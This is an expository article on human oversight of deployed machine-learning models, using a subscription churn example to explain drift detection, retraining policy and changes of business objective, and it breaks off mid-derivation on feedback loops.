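# Human oversight of deployed machine-learning models: drift detection, retraining and changing objectives

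## What can change after a model is deployed

Human oversight of a machine-learning model means people's authority and practical ability to set, check, change or stop what the model does. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer. It is deployed once an organisation uses its outputs in real decisions or products. After that, the model can go wrong because the world stops resembling the examples, or because the organisation comes to want something the model never learned to do. Engineers have built many software tools to handle the first problem. The second is harder to automate because a change in what the organisation wants, such as one that begins in a budget meeting, may not show up in the data.

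### A company that wants to keep its subscribers

A subscription company might use a model to estimate each subscriber's probability of cancelling (which marketers call "churn") every month, then send a discount to everyone whose probability is above a certain figure, the decision threshold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with a similar use of discounts among digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*. In the first, in August 2018, 806 of about 45,000 subscribers got eight weeks at $4.99 a week instead of $6.93. Subscribers whom a churn model rated more likely to cancel had a better chance of getting the discount.

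The first step in building such a model is choosing a target, and software helps least with this step. *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* (Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl, 2022) draws on 27 articles and eight expert interviews to describe a standard division of labour. A business stakeholder defines the goal, and a data scientist turns it into a problem that a machine can learn. In the example, the head of subscriptions wants fewer cancellations, so the data scientist asks whether a given subscriber will cancel within thirty days. The answer is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the company's goal. The model's objective consists of the target, the measure of success and the costs that the company assigns to errors. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running models in production, starts its list of steps only after people have defined the use case and the success criteria.

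Software does most of the work of training. A pipeline, a series of programs that run automatically one after another, pulls the records, cleans them and fits the model. People decide how to define the examples, such as whether to count a subscriber whose credit card expired as a cancellation. The pipeline runs equally well either way. Software then tests the model on records kept out of training and compares the result with that of the model now in use. Google Cloud gives the example of a churn model, where a new version may predict better overall while its accuracy varies widely from region to region. Software can compute the regional figures, but a person has to decide whether a gain in one region justifies a loss in another.

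Release can be automatic too. In Google Cloud's scheme, a model that software has retrained on fresh data can go into service without human involvement, but people deploy new pipeline code to production manually, after several successful trial runs. The usual precaution when releasing a new model is to give it a small share of the traffic first (a canary deployment) or to run it against the old one in a randomised comparison (an A/B test).

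After deployment, software logs every score, every discount and, in time, every cancellation. A subscriber whom the model scores in March may not leave until her renewal date in December. Engineers call outcomes that arrive long after the prediction delayed labels. The discount also distorts the log. If a subscriber was about to leave and the offer kept her, the log records her as a loyal customer, and the next model learns that people like her are unlikely to leave. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs alter the data it is later trained on. Somebody has to decide whether to withhold the discount from some subscribers at random, which would lose a few of them but let the company measure the discount's effect.

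Monitoring software compares this month's subscribers with those in the training data and, once labels arrive, predictions with outcomes. People choose how large a difference should raise an alarm and who receives it. A retraining policy then determines when the model retrains. Google Cloud lists five triggers for retraining: a person's request, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in performance, and a marked change in the inputs. Some systems instead use incremental learning, which updates the model slightly with each new example rather than retraining it in full. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), the software selects one of three responses to an alarm, which are to retrain the model, call a person, or go back to an earlier version.

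A company can let software replace a model automatically when a retrained version scores better, or it can require a person to approve the change first. The design of *Phorecaster365* (2026), a system for forecasting drug sales, does not allow automatic replacement. Retraining produces only a candidate. A review compares it with the current model and a fallback and looks for losses in important segments, and the release record names the approving authority. The design also preserves each model's input definitions and calibration settings, because rollback, the return to an earlier version, requires them as well as the old model file. Software can carry out a rollback, but it cannot take back discounts that went out last week, so a person has to decide whether to honour them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes broader remedies in an example from medicine, such as narrowing where staff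 may use a model and suspending its use altogether.

### Four changes

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. To distinguish the possible shifts, let x be what the company knows about a subscriber, such as how long she has subscribed and what she reads, and let y be whether she cancels. P(x) describes how common each kind of subscriber is, and P(y|x) is the chance that a subscriber of a given kind cancels.

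Suppose the company advertises at universities and thousands of students sign up. Students with given habits still cancel at the same rate as before, but there are now more of them. This is a covariate shift, because P(x) has changed and P(y|x) has not. The model may still predict well, or it may do badly because its training data included few students.

If a rival launches a cheaper service, more subscribers may leave even though they are the same people with the same reading habits. This is concept drift, a change in P(y|x) over time. (Google Cloud uses "concept drift" for significant changes in the inputs, which count here as covariate shift.) The *Globe* may have experienced concept drift. Yang and colleagues compared their first experiment with the second, which began in July 2019, and found some evidence that the relationship between subscribers' characteristics and their responses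 had changed. They used only the second experiment to design the next discount policy, partly for that reason and partly because the two experiments had only one offer in common.

The costs of errors can change even when subscribers' behaviour does not. *The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (2020) sets out the sums in a retention campaign: the cost of contacting a customer, the cost of the incentive if she accepts it, and the value of a customer who stays. These give a rough rule that a discount pays when p × s × V is greater than C, where p is the probability that a subscriber will cancel, s is the share of would-be cancellers whom the offer keeps, V is the value of keeping one, and C is the cost of an offer. The decision threshold for p is therefore C / (s × V).

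The *Globe*'s discount cost it $1.94 a week for eight weeks, or $15.52 in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a subscriber is worth $200 and the offer keeps one in four subscribers who would otherwise cancel. The threshold is then 15.52 / (200 × 0.25), or about 0.31. Now suppose the company runs short of cash, cares less about revenue in later years, and lowers the value of a kept subscriber to $100. The threshold doubles to about 0.62, although the model's scores are as accurate as before. An engineer can make the change by editing one number, but only if someone tells them about the new value.

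The target itself can change as well. The head of subscriptions may notice that the company never really wanted to know who would cancel. It wanted to know who would stay *because of* the discount. That is a different quantity:

τ(x) = P(stays | x, discount) − P(stays | x, no discount)

Marketers use "uplift" to mean the change in a customer's behavior that an offer causes. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) sorts customers into four groups on this basis. "Lost causes" will leave whatever the company does, "sleeping dogs" leave because the company contacted them, and "sure things" would have stayed anyway. Only "persuadables" stay because of a discount, so they are the only group worth offering it to. A model that predicts cancellation can give a lost cause and a persuadable the same score.

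In the field experiment reported in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, 6% of customers left within three months when the firm made no recommendation, and 10% left when it recommended a cheaper plan. The firm gave advice rather than a discount, so the figures do not carry over directly to discounts, but they do show that contact can drive some customers ("sleeping dogs") away. In 2018, the marketing scholar Eva Ascarza used data from a wireless company and a membership organisation to compare targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their likely response to the offer. Targeting by likely response instead of risk cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's award notice, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. The comparison rests on simulations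 with the field data, as Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, so it is weaker evidence than a live test of the two policies.

Later cases support the same conclusion. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a subscription e-commerce service that had sent offers to every customer with a retention score below 0.391. The policy that replaced this rule selected only 6.47% of customers and retained more customers than the rule had. Customers with very low retention scores turned out to react badly to the messages. At the *Globe*, where the aim was three-year revenue, the policy that Yang and colleagues learned from their first experiment would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. It favoured some subscribers with very low risk even more than those at the highest risk.

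A company cannot get from the old target to the new one by retraining on its ordinary logs. The logs record who cancelled, but not what the same person would have done with the opposite treatment. Nobody can observe that directly, which is why Ascarza and the *Globe* researchers both needed randomised trials. Retraining the old model on fresh data only updates its predictions of the old target.

The arrival of the students and the rival's launch are changes in the world. The new value of a subscriber and the new target are changes of objective, because they change what the company wants, whether or not the data shift at the same time. The two kinds of change often occur together. A rival's price cut, for example, can alter how subscribers behave and also make the company rethink what a subscriber is worth. Shifts in the inputs appear in the logs, and concept drift can be detected once the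 labels arrive, within mathematical limits, but a change of objective has to be written down by a person.

### From drift detectors to engineering agents

Researchers first studied changes in the world. Work on concept drift goes back to the 1980s, when they studied programs that learned from one example at a time and had to revise their rules when the pattern behind the examples changed. Drift detectors followed in the 2000s. These are statistical tests that run alongside a model and raise an alarm, which somebody still has to act on. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* cites Gama and colleagues (2004) and Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) as representative. Later, MLOps (machine learning operations) linked monitoring, retraining and release in one automated pipeline. It applied to models the ideas of DevOps, a movement of 2008 and 2009 that combined developing software with running it.

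By 2026, software was doing some of the engineers' work. *AutoLR* (2026) describes an agent, a language model that acts through tools, for improving recommender systems. Given a business objective, the agent proposes changes, writes the code, trains and evaluates models, and packages the promising ones for a launch review. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) ran a similar system on a search-ranking model at Meta for 31 days. It completed 1,097 candidate experiments and kept 325 changes, and the final model raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test. Engineers still designed the objective, directed the search and carried out the final review.

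An earlier version of the Meta system optimised a measure of how well the model predicted clicks. The measure gave too much weight to results that were trivially easy to predict, so a better score did not reliably mean better results with users. The engineers discovered this and replaced the measure with a weighted mix, 30% on clicks and 70% on what people did afterwards. The new objective still did not account for speed. The winning model made search suggestions appear more slowly, and Li and colleagues remark that an agent optimising quality alone does not reveal this slowdown.

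*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which one agent rewrites the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model learns to maximise, and another tests the best candidates in live experiments. One of the new rewards beat the version that engineers had built by hand. The agents can look for a reward that is a better proxy for the company's goals, but their prompts suggest that the company still sets those goals. The prompts list the top business metrics in order of importance and the limits the agents must respect, and engineers review the results of the experiments. This is a more modest role than Wang and colleagues imply when they write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success".

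### Three jobs for people

"A human is in control" can describe three different jobs. At the subscription company, a customer-service worker may review individual predictions and stop a discount that makes no sense. A product manager may approve each new version of the model before it goes live. The head of subscriptions sets the objective. In a small firm, one person might do all three jobs, but each requires different information and powers.

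The usual terms for human oversight blur these distinctions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A human *in* the loop approves each decision, a human *on* the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. None of these roles clearly includes approving new versions. People also use the terms inconsistently. Li and colleagues call their system "human-on-the-loop", but their engineers also designed and replaced the objective, which makes them humans over the loop by these definitions.

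The confusion causes practical problems, because doing one job carefully does not make up for neglecting another. The customer-service worker can spot that a subscriber on the list renewed yesterday, but she sees one case at a time, so she cannot tell that half the people on the list would have stayed without a discount. The product manager is right to approve version 8 because it predicts cancellations better than version 7, even if the company should have stopped predicting cancellations a year ago. Only the head of subscriptions can change the target, and she is easy to leave out of the process. In the workflow that Kreuzberger and colleagues describe, the business stakeholder defines the problem in step one. When monitoring later finds a fault, the information goes to the data scientists' experiments, the data engineers and the scheduler that starts retraining, but the paper does not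 list the stakeholder as a recipient. Four of Google Cloud's five retraining triggers respond to the calendar, to data or to performance. A change of objective can lead to retraining only through the fifth, a person's request, and the person who changed her mind has to know that there is a model to retrain.

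## Theory: what drift detectors can and cannot see

Software can retrain a model in response to a change only if the change leaves a trace in the data that have arrived so far. The joint distribution of the inputs x and the outcome y splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

A distribution shift must change either P(x), the distribution of inputs, or P(y|x), the distribution of outcomes given those inputs, or both. Software can estimate P(x) immediately because inputs arrive with every prediction, but it needs outcomes to estimate P(y|x).

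Some drift detectors compare recent inputs with those of an earlier period. Others compare the distribution of the model's outputs, such as churn scores, each of which condenses many inputs into one number. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares how much each input contributed to the scores in the training data and in the new data. Detectors that track errors have to wait for labels.

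### Comparing inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one input at a time. It takes a reference sample of n subscribers and a recent sample of m. For every value v it computes the share of each sample at or below v, F_ref(v) and F_new(v), and finds the widest gap:

D = max |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

If both samples come from the same distribution and are fairly large, D exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm) about 5% of the time.

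Suppose the input is how long someone has subscribed. In the reference sample of 1,000 people, 20% joined within the past ninety days. In a sample of 1,000 taken after the university campaign, 27% did. If that is the widest gap, D is 0.07, which exceeds the threshold of 0.061, and the test raises an alarm. With 100 people in each sample, the threshold would be 0.19, and the same gap would not raise an alarm. With 100,000 in each, the threshold would be about 0.006, and a gap of less than one percentage point would be enough to raise one.

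Financial firms often use the population stability index (PSI) instead, which ignores sample size. To compute it, they sort people into bins, calculate (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) for each bin, and add up the results. If students go from 10% to 25% of subscribers, a two-bin index comes to 0.16, which is below the usual alarm level of 0.2. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) counts that level among industry heuristics without theoretical grounding.

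Testing inputs one by one can miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half the subscribers used to read both sport and politics and half read neither, and now half read only sport and half only politics. Each section still has 50% of subscribers as readers, so D is zero for both inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is near 1 for similar records and near 0 for very different ones, such as exp(−distance²). With x and x′ drawn independently from the old population and z and z′ from the new one,

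MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)]

Reading a section counts as 1 and not reading it counts as 0. Two random subscribers from the old population are identical half the time (k = 1) and differ on both sections half the time (k = e⁻² = 0.135), so k averages 0.568. The new population gives the same average. An old and a new subscriber always differ on exactly one section, so k is e⁻¹, or 0.368. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, whereas identical populations would give zero. To set the threshold for real samples, software can shuffle the "old" and "new" tags many times, recompute the statistic each time, and raise an alarm if the value from the original tags exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

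### Tracking errors

Once labels arrive, a detector can treat each prediction as a 0 (right) or a 1 (wrong) and look for a rise in the average. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, describes several ways to do this. CUSUM adds up how far each observation exceeds its normal level, less a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The Drift Detection Method stores the lowest error rate so far, p_min, and its standard deviation, s_min. It issues a warning when the current rate plus its standard deviation reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares a change at p_min + 3s_min. The current rate averages over every example since the last change, so after a long stable period it responds slowly to new errors.

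Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, dealt with this problem by letting the data determine how far back to look. Their algorithm, ADWIN, keeps a growing window of recent observations. After each new one it tries every way of splitting the window into an older part W₁ and a newer part W₂. If the two averages differ by more than a bound, it discards W₁ and carries on with W₂. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, use a slightly simplified bound:

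ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2|W₁|) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2|W₂|)

Here |W| is the number of observations in a part, and a smaller δ makes false alarms rarer.

Suppose a churn model was wrong on 10% of 400 predictions and has been wrong on 30% since a rival launched its service. With δ set to 0.01, the bound after 100 new outcomes is 0.076 + 0.152 = 0.228. This is more than the gap of 0.20 between the two error rates, so the window keeps growing. At about 150 new outcomes the bound falls to 0.20, and ADWIN drops the 400 old observations.

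The guarantee against false alarms needs a much smaller δ than that. Komiyama and colleagues point out that Bifet and Gavaldà's proof treats the window's length as fixed, when it depends on the data. Their own proof covers a stream of T observations and sets δ to 1/T³, which keeps the chance of any false cut in an unchanging stream to at most 2/T. For T = 1,000, the bound with 400 old and 600 new outcomes is 0.29, so a rise in the error rate from 10% to 30% would go undetected for the whole stream. A larger δ gives faster alarms, but the proof no longer applies.

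### Why monitoring without labels misses pure concept drift

Let T be any number that a monitor computes from the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, such as D, MMD², the average churn score or the output of a neural network. The monitor raises an alarm when T exceeds a threshold c. Its false-alarm rate is α = P(T > c) when nothing has changed.

Let P(y|x) change in any way while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. T is a function of the inputs alone, so its distribution also stays the same, and the chance of an alarm, P(T > c), is still α, the false-alarm rate before the drift. Adding the model's scores does not help, since a score is also a function of x, and neither does collecting more inputs.

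As an exaggerated example, suppose half the subscribers read daily and half occasionally, and 20% of daily readers and 80% of occasional readers cancel. A model that predicts that only occasional readers will cancel is right 80% of the time. If the two rates swap, its accuracy falls to 20%, even though its inputs and scores haven't changed. Gama et al. (2013) give the more natural example of a person whose interests change while the supply of news articles stays the same.

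Experiments agree with the proof, though some are weak tests of it. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) injected artificial drift into records of 1.37 million loans. Pure concept drift did not change any of the four label-free measures at all. The injection altered only the labels, which the measures do not use, so this result is more a check of the software than a test of the theory. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives a better picture of how drift can go undetected in practice. In its simulation with 22 inputs, the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without a reliable signal from any unlabelled monitor.

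The proof does not cover drift that also changes the inputs. For example, a rival's launch might lead people to read less for a few weeks before they cancel, and an input test could detect that. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that work without labels rely on the assumption that P(x) and P(y|x) often change together. Solozobov also lists disagreement between models as a possible sign of concept drift. If both models are frozen, however, their disagreement is another function of x, so the proof applies to it. Disagreement can help only if one of the models has learned from recent labels.

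*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled data are enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and some assumption about the shift together uniquely specify the new P(y|x). Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore depends on such an assumption. The simplest is covariate shift, which assumes that P(y|x) stays the same.

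*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) uses a weaker assumption and illustrates it with customer churn. Cancellations rise in some states and fall in others, but within each state, leavers still resemble earlier leavers and stayers resemble earlier stayers. If a state's subscribers now look more like leavers, more of them are probably leaving. The method reweights the old labelled records until their inputs match the new ones, with weights that depend only on the outcome and a few inputs. On real datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But where the assumption is strong enough to give a unique answer, it also implies that P(y|x) cannot change while P(x) stays the same. This rules out pure concept drift, and nobody can check from unlabelled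 data whether that is correct.

### Alarms for harmless shifts

Input tests can also raise alarms about harmless changes. The students in the earlier example may be easy to predict, in which case the alarm is statistically correct but there is nothing to fix. Solozobov reports that Eck and colleagues ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on deployed supply-chain models and found that every result was highly significant but none was operationally meaningful.

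Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harm directly. A person chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and a tolerated increase, ε_tol. The test computes an upper bound U on the model's average loss before deployment, using held-out labelled data. As production labels arrive it updates a lower bound L on the average loss since deployment, and it raises an alarm when

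L > U + ε_tol

In one of their simulations, 1,000 held-out cases gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on U. If a churn model was wrong on 10% of such a sample, U would be about 12.5%. If the company tolerates 5 points more, the alarm sounds once L passes about 17.5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test uses a confidence sequence for L, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, so a company can check L after every label and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one look at the data. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated recomputing an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate as data came in, the chance that it had failed at least once soon rose well above 10%. Dividing the error allowance among the successive looks restores the guarantee but makes real changes harder to detect.

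The size of a visible change was a poor guide to how much harm it did. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed blurred, scribbled-on and displaced images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Displacing the digits looks the least serious to a person, but it was the only change that consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points.

The method allows any kind of shift, but it needs a loss with a fixed maximum, independent observations, and labels, which may come late. When a discount keeps a subscriber who would have left, the log counts the prediction as wrong. A good campaign could therefore also set off the alarm, unless the test uses only subscribers from whom the company randomly withheld the offer.

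Averaging all outcomes since deployment also slows detection. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 10,000 outcomes, the overall average takes about 3,300 more outcomes to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every time step and an alarm is raised when any test raises one. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will probably come eventually, though the average wait for one is at least 1/δ steps.

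### Estimated errors in place of missing labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to estimate the first one's errors when labels take too long to arrive. These estimates can be crude, because the second model only has to separate high-error cases from low-error ones. The method uses a labelled calibration sample to set one cut-off for actual error and another for estimated error, limiting how many of the flagged cases may have low error. In production, the test tracks the share of cases whose estimated error is above the cut-off.

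The proof of false-alarm control assumes that, on average over time, cases with a high estimated error and a low true error are no more common in production than in calibration. Amoukou and colleagues do not say the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

They tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, and counted a shift as harmful if the same test flagged it when given the true errors. The method caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. On US census data, with real differences between states and years, the method's false alarms fell to about 2%, but it caught only 48% of harmful shifts. The assumption protects against false alarms but does not guarantee detection. The estimated error also depends only on x, so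 this method misses pure concept drift too.

Confidence-based performance estimation goes further and estimates a model's accuracy. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the method, which treats each score as a true probability and adds the scores up. For example, if four subscribers have scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and the decision threshold is 0.31, the first two get a discount. The expected number of leavers among those two is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so estimated precision is 1.3 / 2, or 65%. The other two are expected to include 0.3 leavers and 1.7 people who stay, so estimated accuracy is (1.3 + 1.7) / 4, or 75%.

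The scores have to be calibrated on current data, so that half of the people who score 0.5 now actually leave. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) shows that the averages are unbiased when the scores are calibrated, and warns that drift erodes calibration. Concept drift is the obvious cause, and Solozobov notes that the resulting estimates are typically too optimistic. Covariate shift can also break calibration. Suppose the people who score 0.5 are half students, who leave at a rate of 70%, and half others, who leave at 30%. If students become three-quarters of that group, 60% of it will leave, but the method will still report 50%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing confidence-based methods also generalise poorly to imbalanced data, where one outcome is rare, and it calibrates each class separately in response.

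A small number of true labels removes much of the guesswork. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label the unlabelled cases and then correct the result with a few real outcomes. In its simplest form the estimate is

loss on synthetic labels + (true loss − synthetic loss, on the labelled cases)

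Say synthetic labels give an error rate of 12% overall, but 11% on the cases with real labels, where the true rate is 18%. The method adds the 7-point difference, so the corrected estimate is 19%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the synthetic labels are, though worse labels make the estimate noisier. The method needs some real labels in every round, from the same population as the other cases. A company can buy these if an expert can label a picture today, but a lender has to wait until next year to learn which loans default.

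### Hundreds of features and late labels

A churn model might use 200 inputs. Testing each for drift at the 5% level gives ten false alarms on average when nothing has changed. If the inputs were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would exceed 99.99%. Monthly testing would produce about 120 false alarms a year.

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each input then gets a level of 0.025%, which raises the threshold in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov example from 0.061 to 0.095, so the students' gap of 0.07 no longer triggers an alarm. Testing the model's scores instead reduces 200 tests to one, but it misses input changes that cancel out in the score.

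Detectors that use labels avoid most of these problems, but they have to wait for the labels. Solozobov puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. The ADWIN example needed about 150 outcomes from after the rival's launch. If the target is cancellation within thirty days, a full set of those outcomes cannot exist until thirty days after the first affected scores, however many subscribers there are. Partial labels are misleading in the meantime, because cancellations are known at once but a subscriber can be labelled as staying only when the thirty days are up.

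*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* measured how delayed labels affect drift detection. Its simulated service handled 300 cases a day, and its detector raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm came shortly after the decline began. A one-week delay in labels postponed the alarm by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alarm within the simulated period.

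### What a person has to choose

| Detector | Reference period | Threshold | Tolerated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD | The sample that counts as normal | Significance level | None; any difference counts |
| PSI | The sample that counts as normal | Index value and bins | None |
| ADWIN | The algorithm sets it | δ | None; a fall in errors also counts as a change |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Held-out labelled data | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | ε_tol and the loss itself |
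| Amoukou and colleagues | Labelled calibration data | Chance of a false alarm, and limit on wrongly flagged cases | ε_tol and the measure of error |
| Confidence-based estimation | Data used for calibration | Lowest acceptable estimate | Implied by that figure |

The reference period defines what is normal. If the company compares December with July, a test may report the holidays as drift. If it compares each month with the one before, a slow decline may never produce a gap large enough to notice. MOA describes setting the threshold as a trade-off between the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detect a real change. Statistical methods can measure this trade-off, but the right threshold depends on the costs of a wasted investigation and a month of bad discounts.

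Tolerated loss depends even more on the company's aims, because someone has to decide what counts as a loss. With the earlier invented figures, a discount to a likely leaver is worth $50 on average and costs $15.52. Missing a likely leaver therefore loses $34.48, while a needless discount to someone else wastes $15.52. If drift replaces 100 needless discounts with 100 missed leavers, the error rate stays the same but the company is $1,896 worse off. A detector that counts errors will not raise an alarm, but one that counts dollars could detect the change. If the company halves the value of a kept subscriber, missing a leaver costs only $9.48 and the same drift saves money. Somebody then has to rewrite the detector's loss, even though no data have changed.

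## Theory: when retraining helps and when it goes wrong

Retraining on recent data is the usual response to a drift alarm, but someone has to decide how far back the data should go. A model trained on ten years of subscriber data learns habits that readers have since given up, but training it on only last week's data leaves it few examples to learn from.

### How much of the past to use

In a simple version of this trade-off, training on only n examples causes an error of c/√n, where c is larger for patterns that are harder to learn. Stale data cause an error of Δn, where Δ is the drift from one example to the next. The total is

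error(n) = c/√n + Δn

It is lowest where its slope, Δ − c/(2n^(3/2)), is zero, which gives a best window of

n = (c / 2Δ)^(2/3)

With c = 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 292 examples and the error is 0.088. Training on 100 examples would give 0.11, and training on 1,000 would give 0.13. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best window shrinks to about 73 examples and the error doubles to 0.175. A company that kept retraining on the latest 292 examples would have an error of 0.29.

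Published bounds have the same form. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives the error as √(ν/n) + Δn, up to constant factors, where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. The best achievable error is then proportional to the cube root of νΔ, so eight times the drift doubles it. Earlier work showed that no method can improve on this rate in general. The bounds omit the constants, so the figure of 292 applies only to the simple version.

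Until recently, methods of this kind required the rate of drift as an input, which companies rarely know in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't require it. The algorithm starts with the latest example and repeatedly doubles the window. At each step, it compares each model's performance on the latest n examples with its performance on the latest 2n, for every model in the family. If the largest difference is small enough to be noise, the window doubles again. Otherwise, the algorithm stops. The resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the one for the best window. However, the proof multiplies the sampling error by 21, so the guarantee is of little practical use for a few hundred examples.

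A rival's launch is a sudden break rather than a steady drift. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, analyse this case. For a simple linear model, with the remaining constants set to 1, their bound on the squared error becomes

1/n + Δ²(1 − d/n)²

where d is the number of outcomes since the break, Δ is now the size of the break, and 1 − d/n is the share of the window that predates it. Suppose 100 outcomes have arrived since the launch. If the launch moved the chance of cancelling by 50 percentage points, the best window is 102 outcomes, so nearly all the old data should go. If it moved the chance by only 10 points, the best window is 200, and keeping the older half cuts the bound from 0.010 to 0.0075. ADWIN, the detector with the growing window, behaves roughly like this, because it keeps old observations until the gap is too large to be noise.

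Very fast drift can make almost all past data useless. In simulations of a model learning from a changing environment, *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) found that strong drift shrank the best window size towards 1.

### Whether an update is worth its cost

A drift detector tests whether something has changed, but a company also needs to know whether the change is worth acting on. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining when

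P(shift) > cost of an unneeded update / cost of staying wrong

The rule compares the expected loss from leaving the model alone with the expected loss from updating it. The first is P(shift) times the loss from staying wrong, and the second is about the same whether or not the world has changed. The rule assumes that retraining fully corrects the model. If new examples are so scarce that retraining removes only half the loss from staying wrong, the threshold for P(shift) doubles.

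In Katz's illustration, an update costs about $1,000, counting engineers' time and the risk of releasing a worse version, and a stale model costs $500 a day. Suppose the subscription company's next scheduled retraining is ten days away. Keeping a stale model until then would cost $5,000, so retraining now is worthwhile if the chance of a real shift is above 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%. If the engineers put that chance at 30% after the rival's launch, they should retrain now. If the scheduled retraining were three days away, the threshold would be 67% and they should wait.

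Katz suggests estimating the probability by training a small "shadow" model on recent outcomes and comparing it with the deployed one. If the shadow model does clearly better, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the problem may be in the inputs or the labels. Engineers can also start from a higher probability around known events, such as a price change. Like an error-tracking detector, the shadow model has to wait for labels.

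People supply both costs. Engineers can estimate the cost of an update from past releases, but the cost of staying wrong depends on what a subscriber is worth to the company. If the head of subscriptions halves that value, the stale model costs $250 a day and the ten-day threshold rises to 40%. A 30% chance of a shift then no longer justifies an update, although the data are the same. Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes. Here it does, so the company should measure the loss more carefully before letting software apply the rule. Some organisations, Katz acknowledges, cannot agree on the cost of staying wrong. They can still use the rule to see which assumptions favour which policy, but not to settle the dispute.

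Katz's rule considers one decision at a time. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs over T periods. They define α as the cost of one retraining divided by e × N, where e is the cost of an error and N is the number of predictions per period. L is the most that one more period of fresh data can change the error rate. They prove that the cheapest schedule contains at most

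T − √(α / L)

retrainings. Say a company makes 10,000 predictions a month, an error costs $1 and retraining costs $1,000, so α is 0.1. If L is 0.001, the limit for a year is 12 − 10 = 2 retrainings. The limit is loose. A model left alone would lose at most $10 to staleness in the first month, $20 in the second and so on, or $780 over the year, so even one retraining would cost more than it saved.

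Regol and colleagues found that drift detectors trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive, because they don't account for its cost. Their own method forecasts how well current and future models will perform and weighs those forecasts against the cost of retraining. A person must still choose α, the weight given to that cost, which the researchers acknowledge can be hard to specify.

### When a model changes its own data

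So far the drift has come from outside, but a model can also cause it. Suppose a newspaper predicts how many thousand people will read an article, and promotes each article in proportion to the prediction. If the prediction is θ, the article gets a + εθ thousand readers on average, where a is its audience without promotion and ε is the strength of the feedback. When the newspaper retrains on the results, the new prediction is that average:

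next θ = a + εθ

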